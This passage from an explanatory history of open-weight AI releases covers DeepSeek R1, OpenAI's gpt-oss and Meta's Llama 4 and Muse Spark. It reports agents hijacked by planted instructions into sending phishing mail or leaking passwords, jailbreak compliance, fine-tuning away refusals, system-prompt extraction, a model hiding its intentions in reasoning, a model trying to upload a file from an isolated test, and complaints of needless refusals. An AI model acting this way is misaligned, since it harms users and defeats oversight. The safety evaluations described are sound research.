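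The table compares R1 with V3 and o1, in per cent. The o1 figures come from OpenAI because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from China.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
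| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer, as expected from its training method, but was well behind on factual knowledge.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek revealed the cost of training R1 in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. The training took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 itself for $82,000 and the preparation of fine-tuning data for $10,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News mentioned only the 80 hours of training on 512 processors, which accounts for just the $82,000 spent on R1 itself.

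The figure excludes the cost of V3, the base model for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds about $6 million for it. The figure also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30B model on A100 processors, which DeepSeek had not previously admitted to owning. The United States had banned exports of the A100 to China in October 2022. US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large numbers of the more powerful H100, acquired after the ban, but Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

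### Six smaller models

Few people could run R1 themselves, since it takes up about 335 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. DeepSeek therefore released six smaller models with it, made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning existing models on the same 800,000 examples. About three-quarters of the examples were reasoning problems that an earlier version of R1 had solved correctly. Four of the models were based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, and two on Llama, with 8B and 70B. The smaller ones could run on a home computer.

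DeepSeek's terms for R1 explicitly allowed others to use its outputs in the same way, whereas OpenAI's terms prohibited using outputs to develop competing models. The six distilled models were also subject to the licences of the models they were based on. This was simple for the Qwen versions, whose base models were licensed under Apache 2.0. The Llama versions remained subject to Meta's licences, which required the name of an altered model to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek's name for the larger one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, did not.

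### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, wiping out about $590 billion of its market value. Other chipmakers fell too, as did companies that hoped to sell electricity to data centres. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more processors, but DeepSeek seemed to have matched OpenAI's best public model with a few million dollars' worth of computing.

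V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week, so the sell-off followed increased attention to DeepSeek rather than new information about either model. DeepSeek had launched a free app in mid-January, and by that Monday it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. DeepSeek also charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 through its API, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

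Some of the investors' reasoning was poor, because they compared the cost of one training run with budgets that also paid for research, staff and serving hundreds of millions of users. Reasoning models also need much more computing for each answer, because they write at length before answering. But the tenfold saving on training was real, and in January 2025 nobody could be sure that demand would grow fast enough to offset it. Nvidia regained a little under half of the loss the next day, and demand for its chips kept growing.

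Publishing the weights contributed to the shock because anyone with enough hardware could confirm within days that R1 was as good as DeepSeek said. But nobody could tell from the weights how much DeepSeek had spent on the model, so investors relied on the company's word and on rough calculations like those above.

### OpenAI's distillation allegation

Two days after the crash, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft had noticed people it believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much data was taken or whether it went into V3 or R1.

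Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they trained the V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. But they acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. By 2024 the same was true of any model trained on recent web text. DeepSeek's researchers also told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

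Copying could not easily explain R1's main advance, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from its customers and DeepSeek had published its own method. Answers from OpenAI's models might still have helped at other stages, such as teaching V3 to hold a conversation, as they had helped Stanford make Alpaca. So the allegation may be true and still not explain most of what DeepSeek achieved.

OpenAI complained of a breach of its terms of service. Keeping its weights private had not protected it from this kind of copying. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking.

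### Banning the app and banning the model

Governments quickly restricted DeepSeek's app, which sent users' conversations to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data at the end of January. Taiwan, Australia and Texas banned the service from government devices within days, and New York did so later. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April.

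These measures did not prevent anyone from using the weights. An Australian company could still run R1 on its own servers without sending data to DeepSeek. American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, were offering R1 to customers before the end of January. Open weights therefore have a practical advantage for a developer in a country that foreign customers distrust.

A model run locally can still pose risks if it can act on the internet. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

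The same month, the US Department of Homeland Security went further than the app bans with an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in purchases by civilian federal agencies. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it was unclear how the order would apply to models others had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs. That will be hard to settle, because the MIT licence lets people make such models without telling anyone.

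### What safety evaluations found

DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It gave R1 a higher rating when .the model was tested with the company's risk-control system, which filters prompts and responses, but that system runs on DeepSeek's servers and does not come with the weights. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also warned that users could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning made such plans more workable.

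In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a harsher assessment, comparing R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the updated R1, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around refusals. The American reference models complied with 8 per cent.

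CAISI also tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents based on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or handed over users' passwords.

The jailbreaking result matters most for companies that offer DeepSeek's models to the public. It matters less for determined criminals, who can fine-tune away the refusals of any open-weight model, American or Chinese. The hijacking result is more worrying because the victims would be ordinary users.

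CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The government wanted customers to buy American, but its evaluators' findings did not always support that aim. In 2025 they found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but the next year they found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

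That second study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The two estimates differ mainly because they come from different tests. V4 Pro did as well as the leading American models on several mathematics contests, but on a private programming test it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and a developer cannot train for a private test.

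### DeepSeek's releases since R1

DeepSeek kept publishing weights after R1 made it famous. It released V3.1 in August 2025, V3.2 in December and a preview of V4 in April 2026, according to DeepSeek's list of releases (2026). In September 2026 it published V4.1-Flash, which has 552B parameters, under the MIT licence. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek was also selling access to the model for $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours.

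On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek explained for the first time when it would not release a model. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (Liu, 2026) describes a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek would test each model in these areas without the filters it uses on its own service, then compare it with models already available.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
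|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the normal safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus proof of an ample safety margin |

This is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk, and testing a model in the form attackers would get is sensible. However, the first level depends on what others have published. If another company releases a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish one almost as dangerous after only a normal evaluation. DeepSeek would also record the safety margin internally, and the committee would consist mainly of its own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to check a decision to publish.

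DeepSeek said in the policy that it still favoured open weights. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), drawing on copies that readers had saved, reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it is uncertain whether the policy is in force.

DeepSeek may not remain entirely free to decide whether to release its models. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring developers to obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. But they noted that others saw the proposal as a framework the government could later use to control the industry.

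## August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss

On 31 March 2025, ten weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would release the weights of a language model within a few months. OpenAI had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2, although it had released those of other kinds of model, such as the speech-to-text model Whisper. In January, Altman had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

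OpenAI had plenty of money and customers. Goldman (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that the company had just raised $40 billion and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, explained that start-ups and developers had told the company they wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). An API cannot meet all of those needs. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, gave Goldman the example of a manufacturer that wants AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had no language model to offer such a customer.

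OpenAI also gave a political reason for the release. At the launch in August, Altman hoped the world would build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). By then developers were fine-tuning Qwen, a Chinese model, more than Llama, an American one, so an American company had developers to win back. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) added that open models would help people in emerging markets and small organisations that could not afford closed ones, and would let researchers study how the models reason.

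Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued for a balance between open models, which would spread democratic principles, and closed ones, which would "protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse". Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". The two claims are consistent if the company publishes only models well behind its best. That policy also suits its business because, as Rao pointed out, OpenAI could not give away a model that competed with the ones it sold. Safety and commercial reasons therefore supported the same choice, as they had with GPT-3.

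### Two delays

OpenAI first planned to release the model in June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported that Altman then postponed it because the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", but did not explain what that was.

Altman announced the second delay on 11 July, days before the rescheduled release. He wrote that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI routinely withdraws old closed models, so it had not faced this problem with a language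 model for almost six years. It released gpt-oss on 5 August.

### What the models could do

OpenAI released two mixture-of-experts models that reason before they answer. The table compares them with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had launched in April. Scores are percentages, and the open models were run at their highest effort setting.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
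| Total parameters | 20.9B | 116.8B | Undisclosed |
| Active parameters | 3.6B | 5.1B | Undisclosed |
| Memory needed | 16 GB | 80 GB | Not downloadable |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), with tools | 96.0 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 60.7 | 62.4 | 69 |
| Academic subjects in 14 languages | 75.7 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7 | 16.8 | 23.4 |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model came close to o4-mini in mathematics but trailed it by more in software work.

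OpenAI declined to compare the models with Chinese ones and told reporters that outsiders could do so. The scores DeepSeek published for R1 in January allow a rough comparison, but it favours gpt-oss because DeepSeek had released an improved version, R1-0528, in May. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8, and 62.4 on SWE-bench Verified, against 49.2. It has about a sixth as many parameters as R1. R1 scored higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, at 30.1 per cent.

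The models were unusually easy to run. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each and used that format in the later stages of training, so users did not have to compress the models themselves. The larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre processor, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needed a server with eight. The smaller model runs on a good laptop.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this would have cost $4.2 million, less than V3's $5.6 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, considered this a small amount, counting only the training itself.

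Users can choose how long the models reason. On AIME 2025, without tools, the larger model scored 50.4 per cent at low effort and 92.5 at high. Users can also read all of the reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1. OpenAI did not train the models to keep their reasoning polite or safe, because its earlier research had found that a model trained that way can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. In one published example, a developer forbids the model to say "5". The model uses the number freely in its reasoning, then counts "1, 2, 3, 4" in its answer and ends on "about 4.9". Without that training, the reasoning can also contain false or harmful text, so OpenAI advised developers to filter it before showing it to customers.

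### What OpenAI kept private

OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy. Altman had promised in March not to do anything "silly" like excluding services with more than 700 million monthly users, a reference to Meta's Llama licences. The licence allowed any cloud company to host the models, and Amazon did so from the first day. By contrast, OpenAI had licensed GPT-3's technology only to Microsoft.

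OpenAI did not publish the training data, training code or base models. It therefore released less than Meta had with Llama 2, but on freer terms. OpenAI called the models "open-weight", which was more accurate than the "open-source" label in Hugging Face's launch post, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025).

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components to avoid revealing how its best models work. The model card supports this. It describes the design in some detail, including how the model selects 4 of its 128 experts for each token, but the components are standard. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this was the best a company could do if it wanted to be useful without endangering its main business.

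### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

An attacker can fine-tune away an open model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore went beyond measuring refusals in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as attackers and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI imagined a skilled group of attackers with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not build such a model from nothing. It used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. It trained one version to stop refusing, and found that this reduced the model's general ability only slightly. It then gave the model specialised training in each field, with web browsing, and compared the results with o3, its strongest general reasoning model of the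 time, and with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 (from the Beijing company Moonshot AI) and a reasoning version of Qwen3.

The standard came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level in both fields.

### The results in biology

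| What the test asked | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Above their score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Below their consensus answer (80%) | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below 54% | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
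| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better |

(The 36.4 per cent marks a strong performance among 12 specialists with doctorates: four in five scored no higher.)

The top row shows why the fine-tuning was worthwhile. The published model scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts. A developer that tested only the published version would have missed this ability. The practical-knowledge test was the one exception to o3's lead, but Wallace and colleagues had run it on a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 leads on that test too.

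SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. The version for the ICLR 2026 conference calls the net new harm "limited".

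OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so it underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. That error makes gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did, which is safer than making it seem to add less. But the tests mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and, like Meta's tests of Llama 3.1, involved no laboratory work.

OpenAI had removed dangerous material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount of biology in several datasets, but the reduction in biology seems to have had little effect. After OpenAI trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction.

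### The results in hacking

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model practised on 264 of them, and OpenAI kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on that test rose slightly, by an amount chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. The model card lists the difference as three points. In five simulated computer networks, which require a complete attack, no model succeeded without hints.

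The fine-tuned model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned a good idea too soon. Web browsing did not help much, since the model did not try it in 74 per cent of cases.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula

success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single try and α adjusts for the fact that repeated tries tend to fail in the same way. (If α were 1, every try would be independent.) By this estimate, the model would need 367 tries to solve 75 per cent of the professional exercises. So many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but they would not bother someone looking for flaws in published code on a private machine.

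The hacking result is less robust than the biology one, because better software around a model can correct poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The team acknowledged that its own set-up was basic.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and Daniel Kang, an academic who studies hacking by AI agents. They read a draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

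Some of the reviewers' recommendations changed the experiment itself. OpenAI gave the model more training in finding errors in laboratory procedures, updated an old virology test and tried a stronger set-up for the hacking exercises. It also created the test on unpublished procedures, because a model might have seen the published ones during training. In biology, the model clearly led all the open rivals only on this new test, so the reviewers' recommendations made the study less favourable to OpenAI.

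OpenAI declined three urgent requests. It did not rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because partial trials had suggested little gain. It kept the test on published procedures in its risk criteria, though a reviewer thought the test unrealistic, because dropping it would have left a gap. Finally, a reviewer asked how much an open model adds for someone who already uses a closed one and needs help only where the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused its test questions, so the calculation would reveal little. This was true only because most of the questions were harmless, and a real attacker would run into refusals far more often.

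METR (2025) explained that it had reviewed only the method and had not evaluated "the merits of releasing" the model's weights. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was below High.

### Is a model safe to publish if it adds little?

OpenAI published gpt-oss because even a hostile expert could not bring it up to High, and because people could already download models that were nearly as capable in biology. The second reason is weak on its own, because small additions accumulate. Suppose a dangerous level lies 20 points above the best open model and each new release adds 4 points. The fifth release reaches the dangerous level, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

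The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing. At first it was mainly R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat. Kimi K2 and the Qwen3 reasoning model came out in July, after which most of that lead disappeared, although gpt-oss had not become any safer. OpenAI would have had a weaker case for release if it had kept to its earlier date. From 5 August, other developers could in turn cite gpt-oss as a baseline for their own releases.

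The decision therefore depended mainly on the absolute test. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring only because o3 was itself below High. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's model Astra had reached "Critical", a level above High, in cybersecurity. An open-weight model could be much weaker than Astra and still be dangerous.

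Another limitation is that the study measured what OpenAI could do with the model in the summer of 2025, and the weights will remain available as training methods improve. The team named several things a later attacker might do better, such as collecting more data or restoring the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker in 2026 would probably start from a newer and stronger open model, which makes gpt-oss a small part of the present danger, but only because other developers kept publishing their models.

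Test scores also don't measure how many people can use a model. At four bits per weight, R1 takes up about five times as much memory as gpt-oss-120b. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still make the same abilities available to many more people. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

OpenAI also fine-tuned the model for only two kinds of harm. It tested the model's ability to speed up AI research without this extra training, because it thought that ability was too far below the High threshold for the training to matter. The study did not cover fraud, harassment or propaganda. The model card reports how well gpt-oss refuses some requests of this kind, but the study showed that an attacker can remove the refusals. These harms are smaller than an epidemic, and people can cause them without a frontier model.

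Publishing gpt-oss was still a reasonable decision given the evidence available in August 2025. OpenAI had tried harder to find the worst case than Meta had for Llama 3.1. The result supports releasing a model of that strength, but gives little evidence about whether the next one would be safe to release. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and thought that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

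### Wrong answers and refusals

The models' most obvious weakness was factual accuracy. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2 per cent of SimpleQA's questions wrongly and gpt-oss-20b 91.4 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for o4-mini. On questions about people, the error rates were 49.1 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, 53.2 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 36.1 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI said that small models know less and that searching the web reduces such errors. A company that chose gpt-oss to keep its data offline would have to supply the facts from its own documents.

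The published models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but were worse at obeying the company running them when a user gave contrary instructions. OpenAI reported that in one test, where users tried to extract that company's confidential instructions, gpt-oss-120b protected them 83 per cent of the time and o4-mini 99 per cent. Businesses offering the model to the public would therefore need their own protections. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems.

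Hobbyists had the opposite complaint. Many wrote on forums that the models refused harmless requests and spent much of their reasoning checking whether OpenAI's policies allowed an answer. These reports were anecdotal, but OpenAI had published no figures that could confirm or refute them. In the model card, it reported how often the models produced forbidden content, but included no test of wrongful refusals like the one Meta ran for Llama 2. The policy checking was probably more irritating because users could see the models' reasoning, which users of closed models never see.

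### Use, and what OpenAI published next

The monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues reported suggest that people used the models. In 2026, several companies were still selling access to gpt-oss through OpenRouter, one of them for $0.25 per million output tokens. OpenAI also used gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own new chip in August 2026, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

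OpenAI's later open-weight releases were specialised tools for making other systems safer, and they don't compete with ChatGPT. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes as gpt-oss, which is given a website's rules and checks whether text breaks them. In April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a larger open-weight language model by early December 2026. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November includes GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight language model. One user asked for a 48B successor trained on GPT-5.5's outputs in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

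OpenAI's leaders have not ruled out another open model. In July 2026 Altman said that OpenAI wanted to offer the best model at every price, including open-source ones, according to *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The same month Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The two views are compatible if OpenAI regards open models as a cheaper addition to its closed ones, which is how it had presented gpt-oss from the start.

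## 2025–2026: Meta moves away from open weights and partly returns

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025, just as Meta was growing more doubtful about them. Meta had released two Llama 4 models four months earlier, on 5 April: Scout, with 109B parameters, and Maverick, with 400B. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 17B parameters for each token. Meta trained them partly on the outputs of a third model, Behemoth, which had about 2 trillion parameters and was still in training.

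Maverick took relatively little compute to train. Meta used about 22 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. This estimate is a seventeenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B and leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth.

Meta kept the licence's limit of 700 million monthly users for Llama 4, along with Llama 3.2's exclusion of EU users from models that handle images. Every Llama 4 model handled images, so the exclusion covered the whole family. An EU company that had built a product on Llama 3.1 could not legally move it to Llama 4.

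### The leaderboard entry

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. At the launch, Meta advertised a score that put Maverick second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta noted that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Users soon found that this version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, unlike the Maverick they had downloaded. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The published Maverick then ranked 32nd on the leaderboard.

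Meta had promoted an open-weight release with the score of a model that the public could not download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, later counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the launch. Votes are noisy, so a developer that tests many versions and reports only the best score will get an inflated result even if all the versions are equally good.

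Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied this, and nobody has publicly proved it. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He added that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people involved.

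### Why Behemoth never came out

Meta said in April 2025 that Behemoth already beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the model until the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify releasing it. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back after poor internal results. Staff had since stopped testing it, and the company's new AI leaders were discussing whether to abandon it and develop a closed model.

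Meta therefore delayed the model because of its performance, and probably stopped working on it because of a change in strategy. Neither newspaper reported that safety played a part. Both relied on unnamed insiders, but their accounts are consistent with each other.

### The memo of July 2025

The new leaders had arrived in June, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also offered recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people.)

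On 30 July Zuckerberg set out the unit's purpose in a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligent AI to help them pursue their own goals, but wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. He did not name those concerns or say what would make a model too dangerous to release.

Investors asked about this on an earnings call the same day. Zuckerberg said his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything, and gave two further reasons for holding some models back. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared his answer with his open letter from a year earlier.

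| Issue | Open letter, July 2024 | Memo and earnings call, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Publishing a model gives away no massive advantage | Publishing the largest models might mainly help competitors |
| Safety | Open models will be safer than the alternatives | Superintelligence raises new concerns, so Meta must choose carefully |
| Use to outsiders | Developers can adapt models and run them privately | Some models are too big for many people to use |
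| Meta's plans | Llama will lead the industry and be open | Meta will keep publishing leading models, but not everything |

Meta's position on safety changed less than it seemed to. Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that publishing AI might become unsafe if its capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025).

Zuckerberg's position on competitors changed more. His 2024 argument suits a company that is level with its rivals or behind them. By July 2025 he was spending billions of dollars to get ahead, and if he succeeded, he would have much more to lose by publishing the weights.

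Size is not really a separate reason, because although a very large model is still useful to the public, competitors make up more of the people who can use its weights directly. Llama 3.1 405B was already too big for most people to run, and they used it through hosting companies. Behemoth would have taken up about 1,000 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so the outsiders able to run it would mostly have been cloud companies and rival laboratories.

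### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. According to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026), the unit had rebuilt Meta's technology from scratch over nine months. The model powered Meta AI, the assistant in the company's apps, and Meta did not offer an API at first.

Fortune's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) treats the launch as a test of whether Zuckerberg's spending would pay off. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta had lost few sales by giving Llama away, but now wanted to charge for access to its new models. Publishing the weights would have let any hosting company undercut it. The closed release worried the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

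Meta could also cite a safety reason, though it seems to have mattered less. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published three weeks after the launch, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. This meant that Meta could not rule out the model substantially helping someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The tests covered practical laboratory knowledge and the steps of obtaining, producing and delivering a weapon. On the second group of tests, Meta compared the model with three unnamed open-weight models. A higher score means greater ability.

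| Steps tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta lowered its rating to "moderate or lower" after adding three kinds of safeguard: refusals, detection of people who persistently tried to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The model refused 98 per cent of one set of dangerous biology requests. But the report did not justify an open release, because detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model, and Meta's testers left out malicious fine-tuning on the assumption that users would not have the weights.

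However, the public could already download a model that was about as capable on these tests. If Meta judged releases by marginal risk, the case for keeping Muse Spark closed was weaker than it seems from the "high risk" label. Meta also does not appear to have considered the closure permanent, since Axios reported that same April that the company planned to publish some models again.

### The essay of August 2026

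Zuckerberg made the plan official on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discussed.

He argued in the essay that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, however well its makers designed it. In his view, safety has to come from many people and institutions checking one another, as in a democracy. He asked readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but a whole society with that ability would repair its systems.

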